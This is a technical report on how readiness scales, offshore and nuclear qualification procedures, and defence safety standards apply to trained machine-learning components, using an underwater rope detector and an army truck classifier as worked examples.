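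The newer scale, AIRL, comes from Vasquez and colleagues, who combined Machine Learning TRLs, the AI Watch study and the six dimensions of Eljasik-Swoboda's group. It has nine levels, based mainly on the most realistic setting in which the system has been shown to work. Level 9 also requires a retraining process and monitoring for changes in the data. Their classifier, RAIL, uses language models to assign a level from a project's written description.

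In RAIL, one language model reads the description and proposes a level, ℓ, from 1 to 9. Six others each look for a gap in one dimension and return a cap, c, which is 4 for a serious gap, 6 for a lesser one and 9 for none. An ordinary program then calculates

level = min(ℓ, c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄, c₅, c₆, ρ)

where ρ is 7 if the system belongs to a regulated field and the description mentions no certification, and 9 otherwise. A final language model reviews the result and may lower it but not raise it.

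A model may impose a cap only if the description explicitly states a gap. Suppose the company's description of the detector reports the August trial and states that there are no winter images. The trial supports a 7, but if the model responsible for data treats the gap as serious, the level falls to 4. If the description doesn't mention the missing winter images, the level stays at 7. Vasquez and colleagues adopted this rule because a single language model tended to invent gaps where a text was silent. In a qualification, however, missing evidence has to count against the technology, because otherwise a supplier could get a better score by leaving gaps out of its description.

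Vasquez and colleagues tested RAIL on ten master's and doctoral theses in robotics and computer vision from one institution. The same language model, Qwen3 32B, rated each thesis in four ways:

| Scale and method | Average level | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Original TRL, single model | 4.7 | 4 to 6 |
| AI Watch's version of TRL, single model | 6.2 | 4 to 7 |
| New AIRL, single model | 4.7 | 3 to 5 |
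| New AIRL, RAIL's panel of models | 4.5 | 3 to 5 |

With the AI Watch version, six of the ten theses reached level 7. In one of them, a single object was reconstructed with a real camera. The language model's output described this as a narrow test but still assigned level 7. In two cases, RAIL gave a lower level than the single model using the same scale. For a thesis on detecting tomatoes, for example, RAIL quoted a statement that the types of image in the real test set were unbalanced, and capped the level at 4.

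No experts had rated the theses, so nobody knows which levels were right. Vasquez and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only to have examined how the methods agree and why they differ. The lower levels are plausible, because few theses produce something close to deployment, but a classifier that gave every thesis a 4 would also produce low levels. The clearest finding is that the wording of a scale can greatly change the result. The same language model, reading the same text, gave one thesis a 4 on the original scale and a 7 on the AI Watch version.

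### Whether assessors agree

Assessors can also give the same technology different levels, although the evidence is thin. Townes rewrote the NASA scale in more general terms, added a level 0 and examples, and asked 22 people with experience of assessing technology to rate ten technologies from one- or two-page summaries. Five took part, and four of them rated all ten. One technology received levels of 3, 5, 8 and 1.

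Townes measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It is 1 if raters give each technology the same level, and about 0 if their ratings of one technology differ as much as their ratings of different ones. Among the four complete sets of ratings, the ICC was about −0.1 in the first round. When the same people rated the technologies again at least two weeks later, it was 0.21, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.06 to 0.61. The raters agreed better with their own earlier ratings, at about 0.56. Townes presents the study as a pilot, and it had too few raters to show how well assessors agree in general, but its results don't support treating one person's rating as a measurement.

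A study of health programmes found much better agreement. In *Adaptation of the technology readiness levels for impact assessment in implementation sciences*, Salvador-Carulla, Woods and colleagues (2024) had ten raters assess six cases with a checklist, and obtained an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.90. They had first tried the cases on seven raters and used the results to improve the case summaries and the checklist.

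The two figures are not directly comparable, because Townes's coefficient describes a single rater and the 0.90 describes the average of ten. Averaging cancels out many individual differences. The standard conversion, where R is the coefficient for an average of k raters, gives

single-rater ICC = R / (k − (k − 1)R) = 0.90 / (10 − 9 × 0.90) ≈ 0.47

A single rater in the health study was therefore more reliable than one in Townes's pilot, but still not very reliable. The lesson for the inspection company is to use a specific checklist and several independent assessors. It would also help to give the assessors test records, since they would have to guess at many details if they had only a two-page summary.

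Language models have not settled the question either. Vasquez and colleagues cite an assistant that Betancourt and colleagues (2025) built from LLaMA 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which are now several generations old. Its ratings matched the experts' exactly for four of eight prototypes and were within one level for three more. Newer models might do better, but a test on eight prototypes is too small to show it, and if experts disagree among themselves, matching one set of ratings is weak evidence of accuracy.

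Careful assessors will reach different levels if their definitions differ. The review by Souei and colleagues puts a system tested on patients as they come in for treatment at level 6 and reserves level 7 and above for routine use. *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* (2025) puts clinical testing at level 8 and routine use at level 9. The same medical model could therefore be rated two levels higher in the second review. *Artificial intelligence for Traditional Chinese Medicine classic formula development* avoids one source of confusion by rating a component for a stated use, so the same component can have one level for retrieving known facts and another for supporting a medical decision.

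Townes lists dozens of readiness scales, including ones for football and love, and finds that few if any have been scientifically validated in a meaningful way. *Prompt Readiness Levels (PRL)* (2026) has since added a scale for prompts, the written instructions people give to language models.

### Readiness and performance in service

Agreement among assessors would not be enough, because they can all share the same mistaken belief. The more important test is whether models with a high level fail less often in use than models with a low one. No published study appears to have made this comparison for trained models on any of the scales above. Townes finds no indication that anyone has established the validity or reliability of the original NASA scale, even for conventional technology.

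The US Government Accountability Office's *TRA Guide*, a handbook on readiness assessments, compares the cost and schedule of products that started with mature and immature technologies. This evidence is relevant to somebody deciding whether to fund a project, but it doesn't show how mature a trained model is, because a detector delivered on time and within budget can still miss ropes.

Published research can't easily show how readiness levels compare with failures in service. In the review of brain stimulation, Souei and colleagues placed 86.2 per cent of the studies at levels 2 to 4 and the rest at levels 5 and 6. No system was in routine use, so there were no such failures to compare with the levels.

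Even if the data existed, comparing systems across levels would need care. Level 9 requires successful operation, so systems at that level will tend to have good records simply because unsuccessful ones never reached it. A useful comparison would take systems rated at levels 5, 6 and 7 before release, then count their failures per thousand encounters at sites that were not used in the rating. If those at level 7 did no better than those at level 5, a sea trial would have raised the rating by two levels without reducing the risk elsewhere.

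Until somebody has done this, a company can use TRLs to plan its tests and to tell managers a project's stage. For safety decisions, it should record the test on which the level is based. Unlike "TRL 7", an entry such as "60 ropes, no misses, one platform, August" lets an engineer at another site calculate the limit of 4.9 per cent and see that the test did not cover winter.

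## What happens when the offshore qualification process is applied to a learned component?

A company can apply DNV's qualification procedure, DNV-RP-A203, to a neural network from the first statement of requirements to the final decision, and can keep records much as it would for a valve. But it cannot list every sea condition at the start or every cause of failure later, and each time it retrains the network, some of the evidence it has collected no longer applies. The approval therefore covers only conditions close to those the company has tested.

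### The six steps

DNV has used the procedure to qualify more than 120 technologies, from safety valves in oil wells to tidal energy systems. Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, accepts it as a way to meet the national rules on qualifying new technology. The July 2011 and December 2012 editions of the procedure each had an appendix on qualifying computer software.

DNV GL's *Additive manufacturing* (2017), a guideline on 3D-printed metal parts, explains the six steps.

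| Step | What the company does |
|---|---|
| 1. Qualification basis | Defines the technology, its functions, its operating conditions and the targets |
| 2. Technology assessment | Splits the technology into elements and ranks each by novelty |
| 3. Threat assessment | Identifies failure modes, their mechanisms and their risks |
| 4. Qualification plan | Chooses tests and analyses to address each risk |
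| 5. Execution | Carries out the plan and collects the evidence |
| 6. Performance assessment | Compares the evidence with the basis |

After the last step, the company approves, redesigns or abandons the technology. A redesign sends the technology back to an earlier step and may change the requirements as well as the design. An outside certifier can issue a statement of feasibility after step 3, endorse the plan after step 4 and issue a certificate at the end.

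### A basis for a changing sea

The company already has much of the basis for its underwater detector: the size and distance of the obstacles it must report, its operational design domain, which includes visibility of at least 4 m, and the target of no more than one missed rope in 10,000. Writing the basis down is as useful for a network as for a valve, because it prevents anyone from quietly changing the conditions after a poor test.

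The conditions themselves are harder to define. If a valve has to work between two temperatures, an engineer can test it at both and use physics to argue that it will work in between. The same approach doesn't work for "visibility of at least 4 m", because plankton, sediment and glare from the lamps can each reduce visibility to 4 m but produce different images. The company could add season, rope colour, lamp angle, type of particle and growth on the steel to its list. Four values for each of these five conditions would give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and the list would still omit any condition nobody had thought of.

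*Approvable AI for Autonomous Ships* (Murray, Rødseth and colleagues, 2022) concludes that guaranteeing a model's performance in all possible situations is infeasible. Developers can measure performance within the domain of the training data, but a predefined set of test cases may not show how the model will perform in operation. The paper recommends restricting the conditions in which the ship operates autonomously, and handing control to a human operator when the situation is risky or the model is uncertain.

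The inspection vehicle could similarly stop and call its pilot whenever visibility drops below 4 m. The company would then have to describe only the conditions in which the detector works unaided. But a network may give a wrong output with high confidence for a type of rope that was not in its training data, and the vehicle would then not call the pilot.

### Ranking the network by novelty

In step 2, the company gives each element a category from 1 to 4. The category depends on how well established the technology is and how much experience there is with the application, which includes the environment and the purpose.

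| Technology | Known application | Partly known application | New application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Limited field history | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| New or unproven | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Elements in category 1 have no new technical uncertainties and go through the ordinary design process. Category 2 means new uncertainties, category 3 new challenges, and category 4 demanding new challenges. On the inspection vehicle, the lamps are a proven technology in a known application, so they are in category 1. A sonar with a limited field history is in category 2. The network is new, and the company has limited knowledge of the waters where it will work, so it is in category 4. This ranking is sensible because it directs most of the testing to the network.

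A supplier might argue for category 2 instead of 4 by calling the network proven, because it has the same design as detectors in thousands of other products. But its parameters are new, and they determine what it detects. DNV GL's rule supports the stricter view. A change to any element of an existing technology, including its software, takes it out of the "proven" row, so a newly retrained network could be classed as having a limited field history at best.

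3D printing is a precedent, because the properties of printed metal also depend heavily on the process and can vary between builds or within a single part. DNV GL puts printed pressure equipment in at least category 3 or 4 and advises companies to qualify the steps of a complex process separately before they assess the whole. The company could rank its images, labels, training program and trained parameters in the same way, which would fit well with a process FMEA.

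Manufacturers also print test pieces alongside a metal part and break them to estimate the part's strength, although DNV GL warns that a few pieces may not represent the part well. The company installing the network can test the network itself as often as it likes, because testing does not damage it, but finding test images that represent the sea is difficult.

### An incomplete list of threats

DNV wants the failure modes in a qualification to be "relevant and complete". The detector's list of wrong outputs nearly meets this standard for single images. But a threat assessment also needs mechanisms and probabilities, and the company cannot list every combination of water, light and rope that leads to a miss.

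The team must also justify each risk it decides not to pursue by citing in the register an accepted standard or evidence that somebody has dealt with the risk. An engineer can use a simple calculation to rule out sunlight damage to a valve 100 m down. The team has no such calculation for whether a shoal of fish could make the detector overlook a rope, so it needs either test images or records showing that the vehicle rarely meets fish. The register can therefore grow for as long as people keep thinking of new conditions.

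Lists of failure causes for pipes have been incomplete too, as the torn carcasses showed. But once engineers understood the cause, they could work out which other pipes were at risk. When a network misses a rope, engineers can seldom find such a clear mechanism. The company should therefore add a row for unlisted conditions, with controls that work whatever the cause, such as the sonar, a low speed and an alarm on the thruster's electric current. With these controls, a certifier could reasonably accept an incomplete list of causes, but would need much stronger evidence that the sonar works.

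### Planning the tests and closing the loop

In the qualification plan, the company links each test to a claim and a failure mode, and sets an unambiguous criterion for success. Planning the tests shows that one vehicle would need decades to meet enough ropes to support the target set in the basis, one miss in 10,000. The company goes back to step 1, relaxes the detector's target to one miss in 100 and relies on the sonar to catch most of the remaining ropes. The table shows an invented plan, with limits at 95 per cent confidence.

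| Threat | Test | Criterion | What a pass would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector misses thin ropes in murky water | 300 approaches to different ropes in a tank | No misses | At most 1 miss in 100, in the tank |
| Detector misses ropes in winter | 60 approaches to different ropes at a platform in January | No misses | At most 1 miss in 20, at that platform |
| Camera and sonar both miss a rope beside a steel leg | 60 approaches to different ropes beside legs | At least one sensor finds every rope | At most 1 rope in 20 missed by both |
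| Result arrives too late | 10 hours with the processor at its highest permitted temperature | Every result within 0.2 seconds | Adequate timing on this processor |

Even a perfect result in the winter test would not support the new target of 1 in 100. The company can see from the plan, before hiring a boat, that it has to run more approaches or accept a weaker claim for winter.

Suppose that the detector passes the tank and timing tests but misses three ropes in January, and that both sensors miss two of the ropes beside steel. The company could restrict the basis to May through September. It can't exclude steel legs, because the vehicle exists to inspect them. It could add a second sonar that looks along the leg from another angle, or slow the vehicle near the legs, though slowing down helps only if a sensor eventually detects the rope.

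The company could also collect more images and retrain the network. An engineer who changes the seal in a valve repeats the tests that involve the seal and can often argue from the drawings that the other results still apply. No one can make that argument for a retrained network, so the tank result no longer counts. The company can still run the new network on its tank recordings if it did not use them for training. If it trained on the January recordings, it needs new winter ropes for the next test. Only the timing result is likely to remain valid, since the new network does much the same arithmetic.

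According to DNV GL, a qualification succeeds when its claim is "proven true for the cases covered by the qualification". Those cases include everything between the tested extremes for a valve, but for the detector they are closer to a list of the waters and ropes it was tested on.

### DNV's practices for AI

DNV, a classification society, sets technical rules for ships and offshore structures and checks whether they comply. It has added two recommended practices for AI. DNV-RP-0671, *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023), is a framework for systems that contain AI. DNV-RP-0665, which the standards catalogue GlobalSpec dates to October 2023, covers machine learning applications. DNV's *Taking AI from hype to real value* describes DNV-RP-0665 as a set of assurance activities and requirements that keep such applications in line with their purpose and within acceptable risk.

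Andreas Hafver, a research scientist at DNV, explains the broader framework in a Norwegian presentation, *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI* (2025). He says that DNV-RP-0671 sets requirements for the assurance process. Its evidence takes the form of an argument, in which a claim such as "the system is safe" rests on narrower claims, and these rest on facts, test results and stated assumptions. The company would have to show why 300 clean approaches in a tank justify a claim about the sea, so a test report alone would not be enough.

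Each organisation involved produces its own part of the argument, called an assurance module, and assurance contracts keep the modules consistent. For example, the network supplier might claim good recall in visibility of at least 4 m, while the vehicle builder assumes the same recall at 2 m. Each organisation's test report could look sound on its own, but a contract between the modules should expose the mismatch. The presentation gives no minimum accuracy or maximum failure rate.

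### Bureau Veritas and its 18 documents

The French classification society Bureau Veritas is more specific about paperwork. In its *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (NI692, October 2025), it asks for 18 documents in six groups. The right-hand column gives examples for the underwater detector.

| Group | Documents | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Operational description | Operational context; functional analysis; human oversight and automation; roles and responsibilities | Visibility of at least 4 m; the pilot can stop the vehicle |
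| Risk management | Risk assessment; mitigation layers; bias assessment; impact assessment; plans for reassessment | The sonar stops the vehicle if the camera misses a rope |
| Data quality and governance | Data collection; data preprocessing | 20,000 images from two sites, May to September |
| Model development | Model design; model evaluation | Recall in clear and murky water, with the reason for each limit |
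| System development | System validation; technical environment; implementation | Sea trials; automatic stop if the camera fails |
| Operation | Monitoring; maintenance | Logs of false and missed obstacles |

The data collection document would help reveal the missing winter data, because it has to include the collection dates and any known bias. In Bureau Veritas' example, the developer notes that most of the images were taken in daylight, which might reduce accuracy at night. An assessor who saw "May to September" would have good reason to ask about winter. Under DNV-RP-A203, the company would have to think of this question itself during the threat assessment.

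Bureau Veritas also separates the provider, who develops the system, from the deployer, who operates it. The provider evaluates the model for accuracy, robustness, reproducibility and five other qualities. The deployer then tests the system under real conditions, including partial failures and situations outside its operational design domain. The company could fill both roles but would still have to produce both sets of results.

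NI692 doesn't set a general performance threshold. The applicant proposes and justifies the acceptance criteria. Bureau Veritas can question or reject the criteria for monitoring in operation, and it notes that a maximum error rate of 0.3 may not be strict enough. A sample evaluation report includes an accuracy of at least 0.90 and an average overlap of at least 0.75 between the predicted and correct boxes, but these figures are only examples.

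The sample report also shows how an average can hide a weak result. The model has to score at least 0.85 on deliberately altered inputs and at least 0.80 on inputs unlike its training data. Its mean scores of 0.88 and 0.82 meet these thresholds, but its lowest scores of 0.83 and 0.76 do not. If the lowest score came from winter water, the company would need to know. An assessor should ask for a separate criterion for each important condition.

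A single required accuracy would not suit every product, because the detector's tolerable miss rate depends on how well the sonar works and how quickly the vehicle can stop. An accuracy of 0.90 could be ample for one system and dangerous for another. DNV-RP-A203 also leaves the targets to the qualification basis. However, this means two assessors could accept different levels for the same detector without breaking a rule.

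Another gap is that NI692 excludes the integration of machine learning systems into larger systems, although it calls for tests of compatibility with them. If the camera and the sonar both miss a rope, that is an integration problem. The system-wide argument in DNV-RP-0671 suits that problem better than NI692 does, while the 18 documents would provide much of the evidence about the network.

### A worked example of collision avoidance

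*A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain, 2025), a paper for the Royal Institution of Naval Architects, works through a similar problem for ships. It applies IEC 61508 and TR 5469, instead of DNV-RP-A203, to a hypothetical uncrewed vessel that uses cameras and a deep neural network to identify objects, then plans a path around them. Because the network doesn't learn during operation and the vessel also has radar, the paper places the network in TR 5469's Class II and, when the vessel is fully autonomous, at usage level A1.

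IEC 61508 would guide the hazard analysis and supply the safety target. TR 5469 would then supply properties that the AI should have, along with methods for checking them. Barker and colleagues work through one property, "specifiability", or how well developers can state what the network must do. They require the network to correctly identify diverse objects, unpredictable behaviours, and variable weather and sea states.

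To meet this requirement, developers specify the data and the labels. The acceptance criteria include data set coverage, object types, weather, regions, backgrounds, label quality and the use of independent annotators. The methods include written labelling guidelines, independent review of randomly chosen labels and a minimum number of annotators.

These entries are a useful checklist, but most of them aren't pass-or-fail criteria for a network. A reviewer can't tell from "data set coverage" whether 500 images of fog are enough, and the minimum number of annotators is left blank. The example contains no safety integrity level and no test results. It also has the same problem as the qualification basis for the underwater detector, because developers can't collect a complete set of "unpredictable behaviours".

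Barker and colleagues suggest a more practical way around this. A vessel should start under close human control in limited conditions, and its owner should relax the limits as evidence accumulates. The inspection company could start with a pilot watching the camera at one platform in summer, then add winter or a second platform after separate tests. Each supervised trip would add real encounters with ropes to the evidence, but only from the places the vehicle visits.

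### Blind trials in nuclear inspection

Engineers who inspect nuclear plants have taken a trained model through a complete qualification. They use non-destructive testing, such as ultrasound, to look for cracks without damaging the part. The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) published its recommended practice RP13, *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning*, in 2021. The May 2026 issue of its general methodology (ENIQ, 2026) adds RP13 to the table of recommended practices.

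A conventional qualification combines practical trials on metal blocks that contain known flaws with a technical justification, a written argument based on physics, modelling and experiments. Open trials validate the procedure, and blind trials test the inspectors, who aren't told where the flaws are. Engineers can use physics to identify which cracks are hardest to detect, so they can often test a few worst cases and argue that the method will also find easier ones.

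ENIQ keeps this structure but expects the case for a trained model to rely more on experiments than on physical reasoning. The developer must freeze the model, describe its training data and keep separate data for the qualification. ENIQ recommends merging the open and blind trials into a single blind trial, so nobody can adapt the model to the test. The criteria may include finding every flaw of at least the target size, and the trial may include smaller flaws to show how much margin the model has.

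The worst cases also change, because a flaw that is easy to find by ultrasound may be hard for a model that saw few examples of it. ENIQ therefore suggests treating flaw types that were rare in the training data as worst cases. For the underwater detector, that would mean testing unusual ropes as well as thin ones in murky water. *Machine learning for NDT in the Finnish nuclear industry* reports that the qualification bodies its authors met considered ENIQ's framework flexible enough for machine learning.

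RP13 contains no trial results, but a Swedish plant has since provided some. ASNT's *AI Takes on Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing* reports that on 3 June 2025 the Ringhals nuclear plant became the first to use machine learning to evaluate data in a qualified ultrasonic inspection. The system, developed by the Finnish company Trueflaw and the American institute EPRI, examines the openings in a reactor's lid. An analyst would otherwise search the equivalent of four miles of data for a quarter of an inch that might indicate a flaw.

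EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025) describes the qualification. The model had to find every known flaw in the blind test samples before the analysts could start their own part, and it did. All the analysts who took the test with its help passed. During the first inspection, the analysts at first checked all the data themselves because they didn't trust the model, but became confident in it within several days. At the second inspection, the plant used the model fully from the start.

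This is strong evidence that an industry with strict rules can qualify a frozen network, but weaker evidence about how often the model misses a flaw, because EPRI Journal does not give the number of flaws and EPRI is reporting on its own system. If there were 20 independent flaws, a perfect score would still be compatible with a miss rate of up to 14 per cent. This was also not a direct trial of RP13, since the Swedish process kept separate open and blind stages.

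Slides published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) give more detail about another test of machine learning on ultrasonic data. A model found 92.5 per cent of the flaws and missed three, which implies 40 in total. Its precision was 0.44, so more than half of its reports were false. A newer version, received in June 2025, found all the flaws but made more false calls. If it was tested on the same 40 flaws, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its miss rate would still be about 7 per cent.

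An increase in false calls may also be the earliest sign that the data have started to differ from the training set. ENIQ points out that most inspection data contain no flaw, so a model has many more chances to make a false call than to miss a crack. The inspection company could count the boxes the model draws in open water on every trip and investigate when the number rises. A low count wouldn't prove that the model is working well, however, because murky water could hide ropes without producing false boxes.

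The blind trial would be easy to copy. An independent team could hang ropes at a platform, keep the ropes' positions secret and include types of rope that are rare in the training images. But the company would have less protection against a miss than Ringhals had. Analysts at Ringhals had access to all the data, including the parts the model had not flagged, whereas the vehicle has six seconds to stop for a rope.

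## How do defence safety standards treat learned components?

Defence safety standards classify a learned component as they classify other software, by how much harm it could cause and how much control it has, so classification doesn't require a failure rate. The strictest class requires an analysis of the program's code, which is a problem for a trained network because its parameters determine most of its behaviour. The UK's defence ministry requires evidence about data and tests where requirements can't be traced into a trained model. The US has mostly issued advice on how to collect such evidence.

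### Severity and control instead of probability

The US Department of Defense's general safety standard is *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012). For most hazards, a team rates how severe a mishap could be and how probable it is. Severity ranges from negligible, where a mishap could cost less than $100,000 and injure nobody badly enough to miss a day's work, to catastrophic, where it could kill somebody or cost at least $10 million. A table combines the two ratings into a risk level of high, serious, medium or low.

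The standard makes an exception for software, because determining the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" and can't be based on historical data. The lowest probability level for a hazard that hasn't been eliminated is generally below one in a million. By the formula for trials without a failure, it would take about three million independent trials to support that figure.

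For software, the team therefore keeps the severity rating but replaces probability with a control category, which depends on what the software controls and what else could prevent a mishap. Severity and control category together determine a software criticality index from 1, the strictest, to 5.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
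| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, and nothing else can step in safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware, but independent safeguards have time to act; or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Gives commands that somebody or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with redundant safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
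| 4. Influential | Informs an operator who need not act to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control and gives no safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigour, which is the minimum analysis and testing required. Index 5 requires no safety work. At index 4, developers test the software for safety. At index 3, they test it in depth and also analyse its requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds analysis of the design, and index 1 adds analysis of the code.

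This helps explain why Khlaaf, who objects to failure rates for software, prefers a framework built on this standard over FMEA. But completing the tasks doesn't produce a failure rate, and the standard notes that its table of indices is not an assessment of risk.

### One classifier as adviser and as driver

Suppose an army fits a supply truck with a camera and an image classifier that labels the road ahead as clear, blocked by a vehicle or blocked by a person. The truck could kill somebody, so the severity is catastrophic whatever the classifier's role.

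At first the classifier only displays an advisory label on a screen. The driver can also see the road through the windscreen, and a separate radar sounds an alarm. The safety team could argue that the driver's view and the radar are redundant, independent safeguards, which would put the classifier in category 3 and give it an index of 2. The developers would then have to analyse its requirements, architecture and design, and test it in depth.

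Later, the army removes the driver and the radar and connects the classifier directly to the brakes. Nothing else can stop the truck, so the classifier's category and index both become 1. The developers must now also analyse the code, although neither the network nor its accuracy has changed.

A classifier that only advises the driver doesn't always get a more lenient index. If armoured shutters cover the windscreen and there is no radar, the screen is the driver's only warning and the driver must brake at once. This puts the classifier in category 2, which has the same index as category 1 for a catastrophic mishap. A driverless truck with an independent radar brake is also in category 2, so adding the radar makes the truck safer but doesn't reduce the work required on the classifier. Reducing the severity can have more effect. If the driverless truck works only in a fenced depot with no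 people, and can do at most $300,000 of damage, the severity is marginal and the index is 3.

Category 3 also depends on the driver continuing to look at the road. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Suppose that the classifier misses one person in 100 and an attentive driver overlooks one in 50. Leaving the radar aside, and if their errors are independent, both miss the same person

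0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002

or once in 5,000 encounters. Now suppose that the driver has come to rely on the screen and looks at the road only half the time. The driver then overlooks 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.51 of the people whom the classifier misses, and the combined figure is

0.01 × 0.51 = 0.0051

or about once in 196. The risk has grown by a factor of about 25, but on paper the classifier is still in category 3. To justify the category, the army would have to test drivers with the classifier and count how often they notice its mistakes. The guidebook recommends checking that human monitoring remains effective under heavy workload, fatigue and boredom.

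### Rigour tasks without a counterpart

*Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) examines how far these rules work for machine learning. Nagy and Sivapragasam both worked in US Navy research and safety organisations, though their paper does not state Navy policy. They invented a system in which two robots carry hazardous packages to one recipient. Each robot uses a neural network to recognise the recipient from the side, and delivery to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic mishap.

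They found no gap in the first part of the analysis. As in the truck example, a team can assign severity, control category and index without knowing whether the function contains machine learning. The problem was the tasks for index 1, which they thought were probably impossible to complete for a learned function.

For example, code analysis of an ordinary braking program might cover a rule that the truck brakes if the radar detects an object and the speed is above 5 km/h. A reviewer can read the rule and trace it to a requirement. Testers can also apply modified condition/decision coverage, which requires showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. They would vary the radar signal while the speed is above 5 km/h, then vary the speed across that threshold while an object is present.

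A classifier's ability to tell a soldier in camouflage from a bush depends on the neural network's parameters. Reviewing the code that runs the network can find programming errors, but it isn't evidence of that ability. Neither is a test that exercises almost every line, which may need only a few images because the code performs nearly the same arithmetic on each one.

Nagy and Sivapragasam recommend reducing a learned function's autonomy. Developers should first justify using machine learning instead of ordinary code, then document whether a person or conventional technology could check its output. For a catastrophic hazard, they regard category 3 as the best that a function with real influence can achieve.

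This is good advice for the system, but it only partly solves the problem with the tasks. Moving the truck's classifier from index 1 to index 2 removes the code analysis but still requires analyses of requirements, architecture and design. The developers can describe the network's layers, but they still can't derive detailed requirements for the parameters from "recognise a person".

If a program leaves out some of the tasks the standard specifies for index 1, its manager must document a high risk, then decide whether to pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the risk. The manager can pay for a missing code review of ordinary software, but no code review can cover the learned behaviour of a trained network. For a trained network, the manager therefore has to accept a high risk, change the system or use tailored alternative tasks, which the standard allows if the relevant part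 of the department formally approves them.

### The search for substitute tasks

The approved alternatives would need to be specific, since the standard gives little detail even for ordinary software. A 2017 presentation published by NDIA, an American defence industry association, pointed out that the standard's table of tasks doesn't specify the documents or evidence developers should produce. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) provides guidance on implementing the software requirements.

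Nagy and Sivapragasam proposed questions for learned functions. They first score a function on whether its developers built it from approximations, such as simulated data, and whether the developers used only a sample of all possible cases. A function that scores one or two needs special analysis. The truck's classifier would score at least one, because its training photographs cannot include every person on every road.

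Their next questions concern corrupted inputs and the source of the training data. For the truck, a team might ask whether mud on the camera lens changes the images enough to require more training data, whether enough muddy images exist, and whether artificial mud resembles real mud. The answers could reveal a gap that a code review would miss. But the questions have no pass mark, so two teams could give equally full answers and reach different decisions.

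A later presentation, *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems* (Nagy, 2022), lists fourteen rigour tasks for AI across five stages of development and puts the first nine into an AI development plan. A program could propose these as tailored tasks, but they are one engineer's suggestions and not part of the standard. According to a biography published that year, Nagy was leading a joint effort to turn such tasks into standards.

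According to a 2023 talk published by NDIA, MIL-STD-882E contained no guidance on AI or machine learning and was under revision. According to slides from October 2024, also published by NDIA, a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and a new edition, MIL-STD-882F, would follow in increments if approved. In June 2026, GlobalSpec's catalogue still listed *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) as the current version.

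The testing guidebook doesn't fill the gap either. It refers readers to MIL-STD-882E for a fuller description of safety engineering and leaves a more detailed discussion of the testers' role in it to a future release. An American team with a category 1 classifier can therefore follow both documents and still have no official list of tasks to replace the code analysis. The US Army's aviation and missile safety office sees a need to adapt the techniques and criteria for assessing risk, according to DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*.

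### What JSP 936 requires instead

In traditional software, engineers trace each system requirement to a high-level software requirement, then to a low-level one that describes how the program will meet it, and finally to the code and its tests. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, acknowledges that machine learning often breaks this chain at the low-level requirements.

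Where requirements can no longer be traced, developers must show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement. The high-level requirements must also describe the operating context, including how the training and test data should be distributed. For the truck, "stop for people" might require images of people standing, crouching and lying down, in camouflage and ordinary clothes, by day and at night. A reviewer can trace "at night" to a set of images and a test result, but not to any parameter.

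Tracing requirements to training data is a workable but weaker substitute for tracing them to code. Code that implements a requirement does so every time it runs under the same conditions, whereas training a network on ten thousand night images only makes it more likely to recognise the next person at night.

Developers must keep three separate sets of data, one for training the model, one for deciding when training is complete and one for verification by a separate team. They must test across the whole operational design domain (ODD), including its boundaries and realistic edge cases, and demonstrate that the system behaves safely on inputs from outside the domain. An army that adapts a civilian truck must identify how military use differs from the conditions for which the manufacturer designed the classifier, such as the presence of camouflage or of an enemy who deliberately tries to fool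 the camera.

JSP 936 makes separate data sets compulsory ("must") but only recommends ("should") evidence that the tests cover enough of the ODD. A team could therefore comply with every "must" and still have a weak argument that it had tested enough. JSP 936 also permits tailoring where a team can't meet a requirement, provided the team assesses and manages the additional risk.

The ministry gives no accuracy threshold or scale of dependability. Confidence in the system has to match how much users rely on it, and the people who own the risk judge whether the evidence is adequate. In some cases, developers may argue that the AI is no riskier than the person or technology it replaces. The truck's developers could make this argument by comparing the classifier with human drivers on the same roads.

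JSP 936 also covers "assurance risk", which comes from weaknesses in the assurance process itself, such as imprecise requirements or unpredictable behaviour. Where this risk is too great, the ministry's staff must not adopt AI. MIL-STD-882E has no equivalent rule for learned components. Its rule on incomplete tasks exposes missing evidence, but a sufficiently senior official can accept the resulting risk.

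### Testing advice from the Pentagon

The US guidebook is for government teams that test systems during development. It says comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because their outputs can change with small changes in input and depend in complex ways on the training data. It therefore says machine learning will probably need a denser sample of test inputs than ordinary software, and recommends that testers join a project early, while they can still influence its requirements and design.

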